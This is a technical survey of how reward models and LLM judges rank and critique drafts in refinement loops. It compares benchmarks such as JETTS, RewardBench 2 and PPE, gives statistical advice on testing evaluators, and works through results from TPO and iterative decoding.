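A small judge's benchmark accuracy can also greatly overstate how well it works in use. The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic differ by only about 4% in accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, but in JETTS reranking the 8B version scored 0.039 and the 70B version 0.177. Zhou and colleagues think the way the benchmarks form their pairs contributes to this. RewardBench often pairs answers from different generators, so formatting and tone can reveal the better one. The candidates in JETTS all come from one generator, as they do in a refinement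 loop, and the judge has to identify what is actually wrong.

### Why the critiques did not help

Only six of the ten judges could both rate a single answer and criticise it. Their refinement ratios ranged from 0.941 to 0.996, so none beat both greedy decoding and reranking on average. Losses were largest in instruction following, at up to 10%.

That column is a poor basis for choosing a critic, though. Themis 8B has the highest ratio but is the worst ranker of the ten judges. If a loop never changes the first answer, refined performance equals greedy performance. The ratio is then exactly 1 for a judge whose reranking falls below greedy, and less than 1 for a judge that reranks well. A ratio just under 1 may only mean that the critic did little damage and was measured against a low baseline.

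Zhou and colleagues traced the failure partly to lenient ratings. When judges rated answers one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, they often gave 4 or 5 to a large share of the ten answers, and the most lenient judges consistently gave all ten the same score. Performance could range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on how a builder breaks such ties. Leniency also harms refinement because praise gives the generator little indication that an answer needs repair. In an example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic overlooks the error in a wrong answer, and the error remains in the revision.

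The critiques also focused heavily on style. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 refinements and found that judges gave wrong answers high marks because they were easy to follow. Judges also criticized the presentation of correct answers, and the resulting revisions sometimes made those answers wrong.

Most of the loops barely revised their answers. Llama 3.1 8B revised far more than the other generators, but even then the judge most often chose the original answer in the end. The revisions also covered a narrower range of answers than fresh samples did. On every dataset, a perfect selector would have done worse with the refined versions than with the independent answers, so better judging at the end could not have fixed the process.

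### Why TPO reports gains

TPO raised its generator's scores on every benchmark in the last section's table, which seems to contradict JETTS. This is partly because TPO's gains are over the same model without a loop, while JETTS also tests whether refinement beats reranking. TPO did beat best-of-N sampling, but GPT-4 judged those comparisons, so they don't show that TPO produces more correct answers.

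The critiques also differ. A JETTS judge comments on one draft at a time, while TPO's generator compares a ranked pair. One draft in the pair is always ranked lower, so the generator has to name some difference even if both are good, and leniency can't end the loop early. TPO's revision baseline partly supports this explanation. Without a rejected draft to compare, models with preference training gained little, and the Llama Instruct models in JETTS had that training.

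TPO also writes five new drafts per round, whereas JETTS writes one. A TPO run therefore includes a lot of ordinary sampling, and the reward model can pick a draft that is good by chance, even if the critique didn't help. A fair test would give TPO and best-of-15 the same reward model and count correct answers. Until someone runs that test, the most cautious conclusion is that ranked pairs probably produce better critiques than single ratings, and that the evidence for TPO's advantage over sampling comes from an LLM judge's preferences.

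### Better ranking since 2024

The judges in JETTS date from 2024, and newer ones rank better. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) tested a new family of judges, FARE, on the benchmark. The 20B version was the only judge in that comparison to improve on greedy decoding for every generator and dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator on MATH, it reached 49.85, compared with 29.93 for gpt-oss 20B. The 8B version still struggled to help larger generators on the harder datasets, as small judges had in the original study. Refinement also has to beat reranking, so an improvement over greedy decoding doesn't settle whether critiques are more useful than reranking.

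Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found a way around the ties without training a new judge. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and an ordinary judge then reports only the most probable one. Kwok and colleagues use the average instead:

$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Here $p(v_g)$ is the probability of score level $g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. Suppose a judge gives one draft a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another draft 55% and 45%. Both drafts get a 5 if the judge reports only the most likely score, but their weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.55.

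They illustrate the effect with two attempts to speed up a database query. The correct attempt compared its output with the original query's output on the real database. The incorrect one skipped this comparison and tested on a new database it had created. In 100 evaluations on a 1-to-5 scale, an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score 88 times and preferred the correct one 12 times. Averaging over 20 score levels removed the ties and ranked the correct attempt higher 77 times. It also ranked the incorrect one higher 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did. For a fair comparison, the ordinary judge's ties should be broken by a coin toss, which would make it right about 56 times.

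The full method also averages repeated evaluations and splits the judgement into three criteria for code: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. To avoid comparing all pairs, it first compares the candidates around a ring, so that each appears once in each position, and then compares everyone only with the $k$ leaders. That takes

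$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. For 20 candidates and two leaders the total is 57 instead of 190. For five candidates it is 12 instead of 10, so a small loop should simply compare all pairs.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single attempts. Using the much lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts raised that to 86.5%, while a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. This is better than the small judges in JETTS did with large generators, possibly because the record of a command-line session already includes error messages and test output. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Choosing among attempts by three models scored 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone.

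The method makes LLM judges more useful for ranking drafts and choosing the final answer. These results cover only selection among finished attempts, so they don't show whether the judges' comments improve a revision. The method also needs the judge's score probabilities, which some commercial models don't expose, although Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround.

### Critics that bring in something new

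Ranking well and criticising well are different skills. A judge can pick the better of two answers half the time by guessing, so training that rewards only the verdict can reinforce bad reasoning. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model, a judge that writes a critique before its verdict, partly on human-written critiques. Adding a reward for critique quality reduced the share of correct verdicts that were based on an unreliable critique from 26% to 17%. The model's critiques also helped two other models improve their answers in mathematics, code and open-ended requests. But those gains are measured against answering directly, so they don't meet the second bar in JETTS.

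Other good results for critics are harder to trust. *CriticGen* (2026) reports that revisions guided by a critic improved 73% of answers and made 7% worse, but it judged the answers by the same criteria that had guided the revisions. A loop can produce similar figures while making an essay worse.

Experiments that vary the source of the feedback and measure the result independently give more convincing evidence. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,008 questions that require comparing two companies' quarterly reports, with answers by people trained in finance. When eight models criticised and revised their own answers, the scores of the six larger ones changed by at most 0.2 points on a scale from 3 to 15, and the two smallest lost 0.7 and 0.8 points. The loop also ran the code in each answer and passed the results back, so the feedback on code included something the model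 hadn't written. Only the code improved, with the share that ran without error rising for seven of the eight models.

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a very different task, writing code that reproduces a chart. Its critic compares the original chart with an image of the attempt and lists each difference with its location and severity. The finance rows below show how well the numbers in an answer match the expert's, and the chart rows show the overall score on the ChartMimic benchmark.

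| Generator and task | Outside critic | No revision | Own feedback | Outside critic's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | Fino1 8B, trained on finance | 27.0 | 25.6 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, finance | Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, charts | Visual-ERM 8B | 69.6 | 65.7 | 77.6 |
| The same after further training, charts | Visual-ERM 8B | 78.0 | 76.1 | 81.1 |

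The generator's own feedback lowered the score in every row, and an outside critic's feedback raised it. The outside critic doesn't have to be larger. Fino1 is the same size as the model it helped, and Visual-ERM started as the model it criticises and was then trained to spot differences. A stronger critic doesn't help every generator, since a 1B Llama model gained nothing from the 70B critic. The gain in the second row is also of limited use because the 70B model scores 36.5 when it answers the questions itself, so anyone who can run it as a critic should probably let it write the answer.

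With the further-trained chart model, scores rose from 79.2 after two rounds to 81.1 after three, then fell to 80.7 after four.

Sun and colleagues also used their checking agents during a coding agent's work, to test its claims and send back any counterexample they found. With this feedback, the agent solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath mathematics problems (up from 8 without it), 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks (up from 63) and 45 of 50 security tasks (up from 37). In one mathematics problem, the first answer was off by about $10^{-15}$, too little for a numerical check to catch, and the verifier refuted it by algebra. The system took roughly ten times as long, so ten independent attempts and a good selector might have done as well. Each task also ran only once with the system and once without.

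The JETTS finding that written critiques don't help therefore holds only in part. Critics with special training, a reference to compare against or the ability to run checks have since improved answers on independent measures. But these experiments compare revision with a single unrevised answer, not with sampling more answers using the same compute, which is the comparison the JETTS critics failed. A builder should run that comparison before adopting a critic.

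### Matching the evaluator to the task

Most loops will combine two kinds of evaluator, one to rank drafts and another to provide feedback.

| Task | To rank drafts and pick the answer | To guide revision | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests, data with fixed rules | the tests or rules | failed cases, passed back in full | tests that cover too few inputs |
| Mathematics with a short final answer | majority vote, or a process reward model | the first step with a low score | an evaluator that does no better than the vote |
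| Proofs and long arguments | a strong model that accepts or rejects | its list of errors | errors that it misses every time |
| Reproducing a chart, table or page | a critic that sees the original | its list of differences | losses after the third or fourth round |
| Specialist questions with sources | a judge that sees the sources | a critic trained in the field, plus recalculated figures | a critic that could answer better itself |
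| Long tasks with tools | a judge with averaged scores | agents that run their own checks | running time |
| Letters, essays and chat | a reward model, or a large judge comparing pairs if drafts are few | an explanation of why one draft beat another | length and style that raise the score alone |

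## What reward-model benchmarks predict

There are too many reward models and LLM judges to try each one in a refinement loop, but public benchmarks can help narrow the choice. They give each model several answers of known quality and measure how often it scores the right one highest. This accuracy predicts fairly well how a model will do at choosing among independent drafts, but it predicts less well how the model will do on drafts that a loop has already revised.

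### How RewardBench 2 scores a model

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people typed into a chatbot, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. In five of the six domains, the model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and gets a point if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing therefore scores 25% in these domains, compared with 50% on benchmarks that pair one right answer with one wrong one.

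| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | factual errors, often small and deep in the text |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | it breaks a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | it complies where it should refuse, or the reverse |
| Focus | 495 | it answers a slightly different question |
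| Ties | 102 | a wrong answer to a question with many right ones |

A ties question, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several equally correct answers. The score combines two checks: whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. A model that gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1 passes the first check but fails the second. In a refinement loop, that model would reward the generator for changing "green" to "red", which raises the proxy score by three points without improving the answer.

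Some benchmark domains resemble a refinement loop more than others. In precise instruction following, all four answers come from the same generator, as they would in a loop, and most of the leading models score below 60%. In the focus domain, where the best models exceed 95%, the wrong answers respond to a different question, which a loop's drafts seldom do. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models had more trouble with errors that generators made unprompted than with errors they were told to make. The factuality domain mixes the two, so its scores probably overstate how well a reward model will judge a loop's drafts, where all the errors are unprompted.

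The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 ties questions together count as much as the 495 focus questions. Small domains are also noisy. With 160 prompts and a score near 50%, sampling error alone is about four points either way.

### Similar averages, different strengths

The table shows seven of the ten highest scorers in the revised version of the paper, which Malik and colleagues published in 2026.

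| Model | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit 72B (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
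| INF-ORM 70B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

PGRM, a reward model from Databricks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are half a point apart on average, but Gemini leads by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in following instructions, while PGRM leads by 14 in focus and 8 in ties. Gemini is the obvious candidate for a loop that refines worked solutions to physics homework. PGRM looks better for rewriting museum labels, where many versions are acceptable and the main risk is going off topic. It also doesn't need a call to a large general model for every draft.

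A program is still a better evaluator for checkable rules like those in the instruction column, since even the best reward model in the table picks the wrong answer a third of the time.

These rankings go out of date quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the leaders when the benchmark appeared, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025), but it is seventh in the revised paper. The general-purpose judges in the table are models from 2025, so a newer one is worth testing. On the researchers' hardware, the test takes about eight minutes for a typical 8B model and half an hour for a 70B one. Results also depend on the prompt. Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two formats, picking the best of four answers and rating each answer separately from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. A loop that uses the other format may get less accurate judgments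 from the same model.

### What the scores predict for best-of-N

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks answers in best-of-16 sampling. They ran 113 reward models on responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, using prompts from seven other benchmarks that covered mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and chat. The Pearson correlation between a model's average RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

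Factuality scores best predicted the overall result. Mathematics scores were especially good predictors of picking correct solutions in mathematics and code. Focus and ties scores predicted less, which Malik and colleagues attribute to none of the seven tasks testing those skills directly. Two of the tasks, IFEval (checkable instructions) and PopQA (factual questions about often obscure subjects), were hard to predict from any domain, and results on them also correlated poorly with results on the other tasks.

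The 0.87 figure overstates how much the benchmark helps in choosing among the leading models, because it comes from models of very different quality, and a good reward model is easy to tell from a terrible one. Malik and colleagues report individual results for 17 of their own models, three of which they deliberately made bad by training on reversed preferences. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance works out to about 0.92, but it falls to about 0.66 without the three bad models. A shortlist drawn from the top ten covers an even narrower range, so the benchmark will help less in ranking it.

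The choice of generator also favoured the benchmark, because Malik and colleagues used the weaker Tulu model, whose answers varied more. They tried stronger generators, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice among them to reveal much about the reward model. Using a weaker generator is a reasonable way to compare reward models, but the difference between the first- and fifth-ranked reward models will probably be small for a builder with a strong generator and easy prompts.

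### Why reinforcement learning is different

The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu generator with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Four of their results illustrate the benchmark's weakness here.

| Reward model's starting point and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
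|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Skywork and Tulu preferences | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork and Tulu preferences | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu preferences | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork preferences | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The generator scored 54.1 before PPO, on a slightly different set of tasks from the best-of-16 column. PPO therefore barely improved the generator when it used the reward model with the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores. That reward model was trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the generator was a Tulu model. Although both descend from the same Llama base model, the mismatch lowered the score by about six points. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also lowered the score (last row). Among the reward models without either mismatch, benchmark scores from about 50 to 69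 all led to nearly the same result.

The lineage rule doesn't apply to a refinement loop, because the loop never changes the generator's weights. The Llama-based reward models that failed in PPO were the best of the 17 at picking answers. For training a generator, Malik and colleagues recommend building your own reward model from a top model's recipe, but someone building a loop can download the top model itself. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, said in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that for inference-time scaling, users can pick the best model for their domain and expect related performance.

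Reward models rank text slightly higher when it comes from the model they were built from. Malik and colleagues found this by having reward models rank eight generators' answers to 977 prompts. If all the drafts come from one generator, each should get roughly the same bonus, so the order should hardly change. If the loop mixes drafts from several generators, the bonus could decide close calls.

### Answer pools for a cheaper rehearsal

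RewardBench 2 gives a reward model four answers per prompt, but a refinement loop may choose from dozens. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. All the answers to a prompt come from one of four generators, and each is labelled correct or incorrect. The prompts come from five existing benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, so nearly every prompt has both right and wrong answers to choose from.

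Because the answers already exist, a builder can simulate best-of-N at any size up to 32 without running a generator. Let $S_K$ be a random sample of $K$ answers from the pool, $\hat R$ the reward model's score, and $g$ the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The accuracy of the reward model's picks is

$$A(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[\,g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} \hat R(s)\right)\right]$$

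Suppose a pool has four answers, and the reward model gives 5 to a wrong one, 4 and 3 to two right ones, and 1 to another wrong one. If we draw answers at random and keep the one with the highest score, it is correct half the time when we draw one or two, a quarter of the time when we draw three, and never when we draw all four, because the wrong answer scored 5 is then always included. If accuracy averaged over many prompts rises and then falls as more answers are drawn, the reward model is selecting worse answers once the set grows past the peak.

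Frick and colleagues saw many reward models do this on code. Given one right and one wrong program, an 8B model called OffsetBias ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which is more than forty times larger, did so 49% of the time, no better than chance. On general knowledge, Nemotron did better, with 70% to OffsetBias's 62%.

PPE also has 16,038 pairs of answers that people compared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. These comparisons are better suited than correctness labels to a loop that handles open-ended requests. The main weakness of the 32-answer pools is that their prompts come from well-known public benchmarks, so a reward model may have seen them in training. Malik and colleagues wrote new prompts for RewardBench 2 partly for that reason.

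Frick and colleagues then tested which benchmark scores predict success in training. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by direct preference optimization and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Voters liked four of the nine copies no better than the original. Accuracy on the human comparisons was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Among these strong reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with less popular copies. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted success better than its average score did, perhaps because training exploits weak spots. That finding concerns training, but checking the weakest categories is also a sensible precaution for a loop that will receive every kind of request.

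### Is accuracy the right thing to measure?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, argue that accuracy alone is a poor guide. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn played the part of the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured how much of the available gain the proxy delivered:

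$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the plain generator, $\pi$ the result of optimising the proxy, and $\pi^*$ the result of optimising the true reward directly. If the average true reward is 2.0 for plain answers, 4.0 for answers picked by the true reward, and 3.5 for answers picked by the proxy, then the proxy achieves 75% of the gain (1.5 out of 2.0).

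The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems harsh for 0.75. Their stronger point is that proxies with nearly the same accuracy could deliver quite different gains.

A simple model of errors helps to show why. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus random noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise has nothing to do with the answer. Then a fixed share $s$ of any gain in proxy score is real. Wen and colleagues solve for the relation between $s$ and accuracy $a$ numerically, but it also has a short exact form:

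$$s = \sin^2\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Under these assumptions, a reward model that picks the better of two answers 75% of the time would turn half of each gain in score into a gain in quality, and one at 90% would turn about nine-tenths. Optimising the score would never lower quality. The experiments didn't follow the formula closely. With one model as the true reward, best-of-N hardly ever lowered the true reward, but with another, nearly every proxy eventually did, even at similar accuracy. The formula leaves out errors that depend on the answer, such as scoring longer answers too highly, and a single accuracy figure can't reveal them.

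Wen and colleagues also found ways to make accuracy more informative. Matching the subject helped in mathematics, where best-of-N results had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but at most 0.35 with accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. Using more answers per prompt also helped, which supports using PPE's pools over pairs. The most useful test pairs for best-of-N contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO, which pushes the generator further, contained an excellent answer and a middling one. A loop starts like best-of-N and moves towards better drafts with each round, so it probably needs a reward model that is accurate in both ranges.

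### Reward variance and ranking

Another objection to accuracy comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They prove that a reward model can rank every answer perfectly and still be a terrible teacher. Training of the PPO kind learns from differences in score among the answers a generator is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the generator gets hardly any push in any direction. The *reward variance* measures how far apart they are, and the time training needs to reach a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

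$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the lower limit on training time rises tenfold. In experiments with a 2.8B generator, a reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but scored them close together raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models that scored them further apart.

This argument doesn't apply to a loop that only ranks drafts, such as TPO, because the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the order. Razin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal however small its gaps are. The size of the gaps does matter if the loop stops at a fixed score, picks drafts at random in proportion to their scores, or uses a judge that rounds away small differences.

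Another finding from the same experiments matters more for a refinement loop. Razin and colleagues trained some reward models on the generator's own answers and others on answers from an existing dataset, then measured the accuracy of all of them on both kinds of answers.

| Reward model's training pairs | Accuracy on the existing dataset | Accuracy on the generator's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All from the existing dataset | 76.2% | 58.7% |
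| Half from each | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All from the generator | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A benchmark made from the existing dataset would rank the first model highest, even though it is the worst of the three at judging the drafts it would see in use. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the generator's own answers. This is probably because their ten reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, and wrong labels worsen a model's judgement of answers from any source. Public reward models also differ in what data they were trained on, so Razin and colleagues' case is closer to the choice a builder faces.

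### When the right answer depends on the reader

All these tests rely on the assumption that one answer is better for everyone, or at least for most people. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society where the better answer depends on who is asking. Both answers in each pair are accurate and relevant, but only one covers what that user cares about. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose that answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

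Ma and colleagues then ran best-of-16 and PPO with six reward models. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With so few models, one outlier can change the correlation a lot. Without InternLM2 1.8B, which had the lowest benchmark accuracy but the second-best best-of-16 results, the best-of-16 correlation would be 0.70. The generator was also small, with half a billion parameters. The study is too small to show that benchmarks fail on personal taste, but it gives no reason to trust them there either.

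Its more useful result is that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose to between 98% and 99% when it received the user's criteria in writing. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the same model had written the answers to meet or miss those criteria. Giving reward models the user's past questions instead made them less accurate. For a loop that refines answers to a user's personal taste, asking the user for three or four explicit criteria will probably help more than choosing a higher-ranked reward model.

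### Ordinary drafts and revised drafts

RewardBench 2, PPE and Personalized RewardBench don't include drafts that a generator has revised over several rounds to raise their score from the reward model under test. PPE comes closest, since choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers already favours those the reward model scores too highly. But those 32 answers are generated independently, without feedback from the reward model. After two rounds of TPO, the candidates are all polished and similar, and they share whatever traits scored well in earlier rounds. JETTS includes revision, but its revision task tests LLM judges as critics, not scalar reward models.

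A high score is a reason to try a reward model, and a poor score in the relevant domain is a good reason to drop it. For a loop that revises physics solutions, a builder could take the five or six models with the best mathematics scores, discard any whose accuracy on PPE's mathematics pool falls as $K$ grows, and keep three or four. At least one of them should come from a different base model and different training data, even if it ranks a little lower, because models with the same origins are likely to overrate the same drafts, and comparing them might not reveal the fault.

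## Testing candidate reward models inside the loop

With three or four reward models on the shortlist, a builder can run the same loop with each and compare the resulting answers. The generator, prompts, revision instructions, sampling settings, and numbers of drafts and rounds all stay the same, so the reward model is the only variable.

### Changing only the evaluator

The generator should write the first drafts once, say five per prompt, and every candidate reward model should score that same set, so that none benefits from a lucky batch. Fixing the random seed does little after that, because reward models that prefer different drafts lead to different revision prompts, and the same seed with a different prompt produces unrelated text. Each candidate therefore needs several complete runs, with the results averaged.

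One of the candidates should be a dummy that scores at random. The generator will still explain why one arbitrarily chosen draft beat another and write a new draft. Any improvement with the dummy comes from rewriting alone, so a real reward model has to produce a larger improvement.

Greedy decoding and best-of-N sampling are the other two baselines, as in JETTS. Best-of-N should use the same reward model and as much compute as the loop. With TPO's usual settings, the loop writes 15 drafts plus four explanations and pieces of advice. If a draft takes 600 tokens and each of those four texts takes 300, the loop writes 10,200 tokens, enough for 17 drafts. A fair comparison is therefore best-of-17, or a slightly larger N because the loop also reads longer prompts.

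Kwok and colleagues report the accuracy of a single attempt, of the evaluator's choice and of a perfect selector, all for the same pool of candidates. These numbers also help diagnose a loop. If single attempts are right 60% of the time, the evaluator's picks 63%, and a perfect selector's 75%, the loop is producing right answers that the evaluator misses. If a perfect selector would reach only 64%, the revisions are the problem, and a better final choice can't help much.

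It also helps to record what happens in each round. *AgentV-RL* (2026) swaps verifiers within one refinement loop and reports each round's accuracy, how often wrong answers are corrected, and how often right answers become wrong. An evaluator that leads to ten corrections and nine new errors per hundred answers raises accuracy by one point, the same as one that leads to two corrections and one new error, but the first would gain much more from a rule that protects good drafts.

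A held-out measure should decide the contest, and the builder should choose it before the first run, because two reasonable measures can disagree.

### How big a difference has to be

All the candidates answer the same prompts, so the comparison can go prompt by prompt. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $b$ the number that only candidate A gets right, and $c$ the number that only candidate B gets right. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

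$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If A alone solves 40 of 500 problems and B alone solves 34, A leads by 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.7. The 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 4.6, so B could easily be better. When two candidates disagree on 15% of problems, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points requires about 1,300 problems.

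Repeated runs on the same questions don't replace testing on more questions. Qin, Cao and Xie (2026), in *ATLAS*, ran their method five times on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It averaged 85.86%, with a standard deviation of 0.55 points, or about one question. That deviation measures only how much the score varies between runs on those 198 questions. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 2.5 points, so another 198 of the same kind could easily have given a different result.

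Picking the winner is also a small best-of-N problem, with the test result as the proxy score. If four reward models are equally good and their test results have independent standard errors of two points, the highest scorer will on average look about two points better than it is. The winner therefore needs another run on fresh prompts.

### Two reward models in TPO

Li and colleagues ran TPO on the Llama 3.1 70B model that had not had preference training, once with FsfairX as the reward model and once with Tulu-3-8B-RM. Both runs used two rounds of five drafts.

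| Reward model in the loop | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 | HH-RLHF, scored by FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 | −4.1 |
| FsfairX | 33.0 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 | −0.6 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 33.2 | 70.5 | 89.8 | 70.0 | 0.1 |

Both reward models helped a lot, and the choice between them hardly mattered. Their scores on MATH-500 differ by six problems. That difference would be distinguishable from chance only if the two runs had different results on fewer than about ten of the 500 problems, which is unlikely when the loops sample their drafts at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the sampling is).

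For this generator, a builder could use whichever reward model takes less compute to run. The comparison is little help in choosing a reward model in general, because two models are too few to show whether size, training data or benchmark rank matters. Both also belong to the Llama 3 family, so they may well miss similar errors. The preference-trained generators in the paper ran only with FsfairX.

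The last column is FsfairX's average score for the answers to 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations. FsfairX also guided one of the loops, so for that loop this is a proxy score, as is the figure for BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

That loop should have had an advantage here, since it returned whichever of 15 answers FsfairX scored highest. It still scored lower than a loop that didn't use FsfairX, with −0.6 against 0.1 on HH-RLHF and −4.8 against −4.1 on BeaverTails. The two rows seem unlikely to have been swapped, because the paper's discussion of the results fits the labels. Perhaps the Tulu model picked pairs of drafts that led to more useful explanations, and this outweighed FsfairX's advantage. The difference could also be chance, as the table has no intervals. It doesn't look like reward hacking, which would have pushed FsfairX's own run to the top of that column.

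### Letting three measures take turns

*Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) reports a more thorough swap. Its method, Iterative Agent Decoding (IAD), resembles TPO but writes one new answer per round and skips the explanation. The prompt contains the best and worst answers so far, with an instruction to surpass the best and avoid the mistakes of the worst. The new answer replaces the best one only if the verifier scores it higher.

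One of their tasks, Sketch2Code, is to turn a rough drawing of a web page into working HTML. Three measures compare the result with the correct page on layout match, text overlap and image overlap. The main experiment used layout match as the verifier and held out the other two. The generator was Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model.

| Method | Answers written | Layout (optimised) | Text (held out) | Images (held out) |
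|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| Best-of-N | 2 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| IAD | 2 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 15.3 |
| Best-of-N | 4 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 15.9 |
| IAD | 4 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Best-of-N | 6 | 25.8 | 22.9 | 17.7 |
| IAD | 6 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| Self-Refine | 6 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 11.6 |

The held-out measures rose along with the layout score, so there is no sign of reward hacking within six answers. IAD beat best-of-N at every budget, although its lead on layout shrank from 3.3 points to 1.0. When Chakraborty and colleagues used text overlap and then image overlap as the verifier, IAD still beat best-of-N both times, including on the measures it wasn't optimising.

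These verifiers had the correct page to compare against, which a builder won't have when a user submits a new sketch. All three measures also depend on that page, so a draft that moves closer to it will tend to gain on all of them. A learned reward model can make errors unrelated to the right answer. Self-Refine, where the generator judged its own pages without seeing the correct one, gained only two points on layout from six answers.

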